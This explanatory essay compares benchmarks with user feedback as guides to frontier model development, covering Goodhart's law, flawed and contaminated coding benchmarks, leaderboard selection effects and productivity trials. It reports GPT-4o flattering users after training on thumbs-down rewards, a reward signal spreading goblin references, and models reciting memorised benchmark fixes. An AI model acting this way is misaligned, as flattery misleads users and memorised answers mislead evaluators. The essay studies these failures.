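# Deployment feedback and benchmarks as guides to frontier AI development

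## How a language model is built, tested and revised

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build the most capable of these programs, which the industry calls frontier models. Developers train and test a model in several ways before releasing it, then use what they learn after release to develop the next version.

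Two kinds of evidence guide that work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. For example, it might contain a few hundred software bugs, with automated tests that check whether each repair works. Deployment feedback is any information about a model's quality that comes from people using it on their own tasks, such as a click on a thumbs-down button or the discovery that programmers delete most of what the model wrote. Either can change what a developer works on, what it trains the model on, and whether it releases the result. How much should developers rely on each when making those decisions, and does either remain a good guide once they train models to do well by that measure?

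### Training

Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pre-training the developer feeds it enormous collections of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In the notation of the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the quantity to maximise, averaged over the texts, is

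Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and P_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of that probability is close to zero when the probability is close to 1, but it is a large negative number when the probability is tiny, which lowers the total.

The formula does not measure helpfulness. A model that is good at continuing text may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model at this stage as a base model, generally not yet suited to practical applications.

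Post-training is the training after pre-training that shapes how a model behaves and performs tasks. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to produce similar responses. People write some of these responses, and existing models write others. The examples can cover a very wide range of tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, lists mathematics, coding, science and software tool use alongside role-playing, creative writing and safety. If a model scores badly on a benchmark of spreadsheet work, or users keep complaining about its spreadsheets, the developer can commission more examples of good spreadsheets at this stage.

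*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes a limit of fine-tuning to its reliance on prepared answers, which a model can learn to reproduce without learning which answers people would find useful. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company prompts the model to write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings come from one or more reward signals, which are the numbers that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. A reward signal can come from an automated test of whether some code runs, or from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer.

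Most developers want several things at once. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) and whether users like the answer, and it notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer rates answers from 0 to 1 for correctness and for how much users like them, then adds the two ratings with weights. A blunt, correct answer earns 1 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, while a charming, wrong one earns 0 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on liking, the correct answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.27. With the weights swapped, the wrong answer scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.58, and training pushes the model towards it. The choice of weights is therefore a decision about what to train on, and developers make it partly by looking at how earlier choices affected scores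 and users' reactions.

How much post-training a model gets depends on the developer's budget as well as its judgement. Arcee, a smaller company that publishes its models, used most of its time on a large computing cluster for pre-training. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), this left time for only light fine-tuning and a short stage of reinforcement learning. Arcee released the result as a preview and postponed more extensive post-training until the next version.

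### Testing before release

Developers test a model while they are still training it. They save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at particular points in training, and compare them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company tested for undesirable behaviour continuously during post-training as well as on the final version. OpenAI's 2025 account describes testing many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combining the promising ones into a single candidate. Developers may therefore keep or drop an adjustment because of its score.

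Developers then put the candidate through offline evaluation, which tests a model on stored tasks without live users. Public benchmarks are the best-known form, but developers also keep private collections, some of which measure qualities such as personality, where there is no obvious right answer. Offline evaluation is easy to repeat, and it lets developers compare the old and new models on the same tasks. Anthropic's document gives results for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 on more than thirty such tests, in areas including software repair, advanced physics, legal work and health questions.

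People also test the model by using it. At OpenAI, staff who know the Model Spec well spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate model before launch to catch problems that automated evaluations and live experiments might miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and admits that they are partly a matter of taste. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of a model before release, so some deployment feedback exists before any customer has seen the product.

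Developers run safety evaluations at the same time. In OpenAI's 2025 process, some of these could block a launch, mainly tests of whether a malicious user could get harmful help. The company used others, such as tests for deception and invented facts, mostly to track progress. For its most capable models, it also checked for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and recruited people inside and outside the company to attack the model's safeguards, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators access to versions of a model before launch and considers their findings when deciding whether to release it.

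The last step is a small A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get one version of a model and others get another. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the model, so a large enough difference between them is unlikely to come from the kind of user or the day of the week. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage. In May 2025, it also planned to add an "alpha" phase for some launches, letting volunteers try a model early and report on it directly.

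The release decision has to combine all this evidence, which may conflict. A candidate model can beat its predecessor on every benchmark and still seem wrong to experienced testers in a way they cannot quantify. In 2025, OpenAI committed to letting such qualitative evidence block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Release, monitoring and the next revision

After release, the developer monitors complaints, ratings and samples of live traffic. If it finds a problem, the quickest remedy is to spend a few hours editing the system prompt, the written instructions it places before every conversation. The developer can also return all users to the previous version, which took OpenAI about a day in the spring of 2025. Another round of post-training takes longer, and some faults can't be fixed until there is a new model.

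OpenAI tried nearly all of these remedies on one of its odder problems. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and staff began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that they found ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. No drop in an evaluation score had revealed the habit, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

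ChatGPT mentioned goblins and other creatures more often after GPT-5.4, and a second look at live traffic helped OpenAI narrow its search for the cause. An optional style setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared reinforcement-learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal it had built to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs with creature words. These words also appeared in responses to users who had never chosen the setting, because training had carried the habit over from one context to another. The company also found many examples containing the same words in the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5.

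OpenAI withdrew the setting in March 2026, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so when employees noticed goblin references again in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI had to suppress them with a written instruction. Users had complained about tone, and OpenAI needed a word count, a breakdown by setting and an audit of rewards to work out what to change in training.

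### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers want to know whether a model is useful, but neither benchmarks nor deployment feedback measures that directly. OpenAI calls its offline evaluations a proxy for usefulness to its users. A benchmark's designers choose its tasks, write them out clearly and decide in advance what counts as success, and few real requests are that well defined. Deployment feedback starts from real requests, but it is also a proxy. For example, a user who is satisfied with a tax calculation may click thumbs-up months before the tax office finds a mistake in it.

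A proxy that measures something well tends to stop doing so once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it has since become a general rule known as Goodhart's law.

For example, in 2009 the New Zealand government told hospitals that 95% of emergency patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. *New Zealand's emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017) followed four hospitals and found that the median stay they reported fell from 4.1 hours in 2009 to 3.3 hours in 2012. The reported figure left out time in short-stay units, wards where patients wait under observation. With that time included, the median fell from 4.6 hours in 2009 to 4.2 in 2010 but was 4.3 in 2012, even though the reported median kept falling over those last two years.

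Only some of the gap came from clinically defensible use of the new units. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined stays recorded as lasting between 360 and 369 minutes. About a tenth of these should fall on exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011, a sign that staff were recording some stays as shorter than they were. The paper also found that gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements.

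Goodhart's law doesn't mean that targets never work. This one worked at first, as hospitals reorganised how patients moved through the building and total stays got shorter. The measure became unreliable later, when further real improvement was hard and improving the number was comparatively easy.

### Three uses of deployment feedback

A company can "learn from its users" in quite different ways, and some are more likely than others to make the measure unreliable. For example, a lawyer might ask a model to summarise a contract, find that the summary omits a penalty clause, and click thumbs-down.

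The developer can use the click as a measurement, without training the model on it. If the new version of the model collects more of these complaints than the old one, that is a reason not to release it. A developer that always keeps the version with fewer complaints is still selecting for fewer complaints, but only as often as it compares versions.

The developer can also use the episode as a source of new test tasks and training data. The lawyer then supplies mainly the problem, and someone else judges what counts as a good answer. The contract, with permission and with the names removed, can join a private test set, or an expert can write a proper summary of it for fine-tuning. Deployment Simulation, a method that OpenAI described in June 2026, turns usage into tests on a large scale. The company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, has the candidate model write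 a new one, and searches the results for new kinds of failure. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, contrasts this with the usual practice of selecting test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are good for stress-testing a model, but they are a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask. After release, OpenAI can take the same measurements on live traffic to check whether its forecasts were right.

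Finally, the developer can use the click as a direct reward. Each thumbs-down is converted to a number, and reinforcement learning makes answers that attract a thumbs-down less likely, whatever the reason people disliked them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal of this kind to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Goodhart's law applies most strongly here, because the user's reaction influences every update to the model's weights.

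Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has made this use of feedback routine for its coding model, Composer. It trains on the reactions of real programmers because, it argues, a model developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but has much more trouble simulating the programmer. According to a summary by the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science, rewards come from signs such as whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, and Cursor can release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. Before releasing each checkpoint, Cursor runs it through offline evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse.

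## Why benchmark scores guide developers less well than they did

Cursor's final test of a new checkpoint is useful only if a higher CursorBench score indicates a better model. This is fairly safe to assume when the tasks are hard and valid and no model has had access to the answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks now fail at least one of those conditions, and even a benchmark that meets them all can measure something users don't much need.

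### Saturation and noise

By January 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which earlier models had done badly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement with 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. The organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly, so the low initial scores were partly by design. The best initial score on the full set, which includes some questions with images, was 8%. In September 2025, every reported score was still below 30%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). By November 2026, the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 74.2% for that model, though it could use tools, so the comparison with 8% is not exact.

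The exam can still be used to distinguish leading models, since the other three with a score in Anthropic's table range from 57.2% to 67.7%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. How large a gap must be to distinguish two models depends on the noise in their scores.

A model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose it passes 80% of 500 tasks. Had the designers picked a different 500 of the same kind, the score would probably have come out a little higher or lower. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error,

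√(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the model's pass rate on tasks of this kind could easily lie anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

A comparison between two models has to allow for the error in both scores. If both score around 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a lead of less than about 5 points could well be luck. Comparing the models task by task can reduce this error. If they disagree on only 50 tasks, and one model solves 30 of these and the other 20, the standard error of the 2-point lead falls to about 1.4 points, which is still too large for the lead to be convincing. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when experts have to write each one. So a developer that tries a small change to its training, which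 might add one point, often can't tell from a benchmark of this size whether the change helped.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is across 60 text-only benchmarks, which they found mainly in developers' own reports and in highly cited papers. On their definition, a benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They took the five best scores on each benchmark, divided the gap between the first and the fifth by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and computed the index

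S = exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. On 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends on an unusual choice, however. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of tasks in the formula for the standard error, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 80% on that benchmark and the fifth-best 75%. The index is about 0.03, which is low, with all 500 tasks in the formula, but about 0.85, which is high, with 22. When the researchers tried the full number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order but only 18% of them kept the same class. The index also leaves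 out half of the definition of saturation, because it would also be high if the top five models all scored about 30%, which the paper calls stagnation. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner than about how many have saturated.

A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age still mattered when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more tasks give a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. Benchmarks compiled by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

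Several popular precautions did little to make benchmarks more durable. Benchmarks with written answers were no more durable than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages were 16 months younger on average, which may explain why they looked more durable at first. The study also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test data, but it had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones, so it can't rule out a benefit from secrecy. Secrecy mainly protects against contamination, and even an unleaked test will saturate if models get better at what it tests.

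Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. Knowing this helps a developer decide what to work on next, but not which of two checkpoints to choose.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

People can still dispute what counts as a right answer on a coding benchmark, even though a computer can run the code. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and an issue, which is a description of a fault or missing feature posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and has to write a change that resolves it. Hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, then check whether the model's change works and whether it has broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, filtered out the ones with problems, and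 published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard part of announcements of new models.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated the remaining failures by reviewing 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

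In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the task description doesn't specify. In one, a diagram-drawing program has to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description doesn't cover. For example, the original developer fixed three bugs at once in SymPy's code for modular roots. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had various other problems.

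OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are still 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the leading score was already within three points of that.

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in the training data, can help a model get past such a ceiling by revealing what the hidden tests require. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember that too, but the task is supposed to test whether a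 model can work out a fix.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so for the strongest cases a separate judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identification number. All three had evidently been trained on at least some of the answers. OpenAI published examples but not how often the models recalled answers, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from a model's score.

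OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. In the long run it wanted benchmarks with privately written tasks, like its own GDPval, but in the meantime it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic coding tasks. Under the same kind of questioning, models had recalled fewer SWE-bench Pro answers from memory, and none had reproduced a complete fix.

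OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken.

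These figures don't fit together comfortably. A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. Even if the best model passed every sound task, at least 75 of its passes must have come from broken ones, and any failure on a sound task pushes that number up. The two separate counts give a range around it:

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks | Tasks with lax tests |
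|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | about 30 |
| OpenAI's estimate of 30% | about 219 | about 512 | about 75 | not given |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | about 69 |

Some broken tasks have lax tests, which check only part of what the task requires. If a task requires a function that sorts dates in either direction but the tests cover only ascending order, a model can pass with a function that can't sort in descending order. OpenAI counts such a task as broken because passing it doesn't show that the model met all the requirements.

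But lax tests can't account for all of the passes. They explain at most 30 of the 56 on the agents' count and 69 of the 105 on the engineers' count, though the engineers' figure for lax tests may be low because some tasks had more than one fault. The remaining passes come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that are too strict or instructions that leave something out. These tasks are unfair, but a model can still pass them. For example, it may choose the same function name as the original developer, and it gets the same score whether it chose the name because it is obvious or because it remembers the original code.

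Both audits come from a company whose models compete on these benchmarks. Its criticism would be suspect if it covered only tests that made those models look bad, but in the second audit the company corrected its own advice about a test on which frontier models did well.

### The missing user

In *The Second Half* (April 2025), Shunyu Yao gave a reason to think that benchmarks would still be poor guides even if developers repaired every faulty task. Yao was then a researcher at OpenAI and later joined Tencent, which makes the Hy3 model.

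Yao starts from the premise that training methods now work. Reinforcement learning, which for years produced systems that could do one thing well, has begun to generalise across many kinds of task, so developers can raise their scores on most new benchmarks without inventing much. Yao also argues that AI's successes have changed the world less than one might expect. AI has beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on university entrance and bar exams, yet economic output looks much as it did before. Yao attributes this to differences between how researchers test models and how people use them.

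Yao puts most of the blame on two testing conventions. The first is that tests should run automatically. An agent receives a task, works on it alone and gets a score at the end, whereas a real user answers questions, corrects misunderstandings and changes their mind along the way. The second is that tasks are independent. A developer runs a model on 500 tasks separately and averages the results, but people work through tasks in sequence and learn from each one. Yao concludes that deciding what to test now matters more than finding better ways to train, and that researchers should design evaluations around real usefulness even if that means giving up these conventions.

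The premise about the economy is the weakest part of this argument. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so a small effect on output in 2025 would be unsurprising even if the benchmarks had been perfect. The description of testing is easier to check, and it fits SWE-bench well. The original version has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, an average of about 190 per project. An engineer who had fixed a hundred faults in Django would know the code intimately, while a model starts each task with no memory of the previous ones. The model also can't ask anyone for clarification. OpenAI notes that GitHub issues were part of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors, but the benchmark includes only the issue. Some of the faults OpenAI's audits found arguably result from this. In the SymPy task, asking the user which faults to fix would have settled the matter.

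Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was puzzled by the same gap between scores and usefulness. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He wondered how a model could do that and also do so well on hard tests.

Sutskever's main explanation starts with how developers choose training data. In pre-training they use nearly all the text they can get, so they have little to choose, but in reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks the model will practise. Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. This would do little harm if skill at those tasks carried over to everything else, but he thinks that models generalise much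 worse than people do. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. On this account, training on tasks inspired by benchmarks raises scores faster than it raises the ability they are supposed to indicate.

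Sutskever, who has long experience in the field, presents this explanation as a conjecture. He also offers a more whimsical one, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is consistent with his main explanation, but it would also be true if models had simply improved.

Yao and Sutskever both think that scores mislead, but they disagree about how well reinforcement learning generalises, which affects what developers should do. If it generalises as well as Yao says, better tests should be enough, since developers can train towards them and get a more useful model. Patel suggests something similar in the interview when he proposes widening the range of training tasks. If Sutskever is right, each new test mainly makes the model better at that test, and developers need to find a better way for models to learn. Events since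 then favour Yao somewhat. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices during testing before release. Drilling a model on known exam questions seems unlikely to produce those results, though they don't tell us much about whether the model is easy to work with on everyday tasks.

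### Rankings built from votes

Evaluations can involve users again by letting them write the tasks and judge the answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, has done this since 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes are explicit feedback, and because visitors keep bringing new requests, there is no fixed list of answers to memorise.

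The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. It gives each model i a skill βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

It then finds the skill levels that best fit the votes and rescales them into scores. The method accounts for the strength of each opponent, but it assumes that the recorded votes are an unbiased sample of each model's results.

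In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million comparisons and found that some developers were testing many private versions of a model and publishing only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Each version's measured score is its true skill plus some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to include good luck and is higher on average than the score of a single entry. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

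Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and the organisers disputed much of the paper. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they correctly point out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. The paper's simulations produced much larger gains, but LMArena objects that these depend on the researchers' assumption about how much versions of a model would differ.

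New votes remove luck from a score, but not the effect of tuning a model to please the voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge, so, as LMArena says, the result doesn't show that the live ranking would move by as much. There had already been an example on the live ranking, though, with Llama 4. Meta entered an experimental version that was different from the model people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference.

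The site has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, when a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. The site also publishes a list of models it has retired from voting. It has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores, so developers may still test several versions in private and withdraw any of them.

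### Repairing and replacing benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most of these faults were found because benchmarks can be inspected. Anyone can read a bad question, argue about it and fix it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, did this for six physics benchmarks after noticing that low scores did not match physicists' experience with the models. They had specialists review questions in their own fields and decide whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault.

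Reviewers who audited apparent failures on benchmarks found that the model was usually not at fault. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, they blamed it for only four of 152 apparent failures. One automatic grader, for example, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol zero for the answer P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

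That increase came mainly from the drop in the number of questions, from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it. CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, gives better evidence because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs. The score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The exam may have so many bad questions because of how its organisers chose them. They rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the question passes this filter. Expert reviewers were supposed to catch these cases but evidently missed some. *HLE-Verified* (2026) extends the repair work to the whole exam and tests eight models on the original and revised versions.

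Correcting a benchmark's errors can also end its usefulness. On the corrected CMT-Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scores 85.2% and GPT-5.6-Sol 87.2%. With 49 questions, the standard error of each score is nearly 5 points, so the test can no longer show which model is better. Much of the apparent room for improvement had come from mistakes in the questions and answers.

Developers therefore need new tasks as well as better ones, and new tasks do show differences between models again. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes neither version of SWE-bench. On FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding tests it uses instead, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, its predecessor 32.4%, and the three other models between 41% and 46%. This spread is unlikely to last long, given that scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers plan for this by building larger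 test sets, refreshing them regularly, publishing margins of error and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. This takes a lot of work, though OpenAI found that its agents could do much of the checking that had previously required people.

Auditors also need to check tasks that models pass, because an audit of failures misses tests that are unfairly easy, such as the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and on four of the six physics benchmarks Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt. Such audits find tests that are unfairly hard, so their corrections almost always raise scores.

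## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

A benchmark with no faulty questions could still be a poor guide if passing it differs from doing the job. A model passes a SWE-bench task when its code passes hidden tests. In a real project, a programmer submits code as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before deciding whether to merge it into the main version. They may reject working code if it is hard to follow or ignores the project's conventions.

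### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

The clearest comparison of these two standards is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted or rejected each change and gave their main reason for any rejection.

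Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Attempts that failed the tests counted as rejections.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points below. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

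Some rejected changes were merely untidy. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported fault. The test scores also didn't reflect some progress. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number of changes that passed rose only from 60 to 63, but the maintainers had fewer complaints about code quality.

A developer choosing between models mostly needs the benchmark to rank them correctly, and METR's results on this were mixed. METR estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first under the automated tests with 50 minutes, and GPT-5 came second with 39. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was still first when maintainers judged the work, with 8 minutes, but GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes, level with the oldest model in the study. GPT-5's code was much weaker on quality than the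 Anthropic models' code. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but they suggest that a model's rank can change a lot when the standard changes.

The study probably understates what the models could do with some help. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about style. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that trend was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that led the field when they were released. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

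### Whether the tools save time

Even code that people accept may take longer to produce with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR in a randomised trial. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the researchers estimated

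S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so a model could score respectably without saving any time, at least for experts working on code they knew well.

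That trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported that in a second trial, which began that August, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

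The real saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to their reluctance. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is a kind of deployment feedback, and it suggests that the tools had become more useful. But the first group had also liked the tools, and had misjudged how the tools affected their speed.

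### From code to customers

Saving time on a task helps a company only if it leads to some further benefit. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

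Individual developers taking up AI accounted for only part of that increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, AI use was associated with about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused. Heavy users gained most, but this may be because productive people use the tools more.

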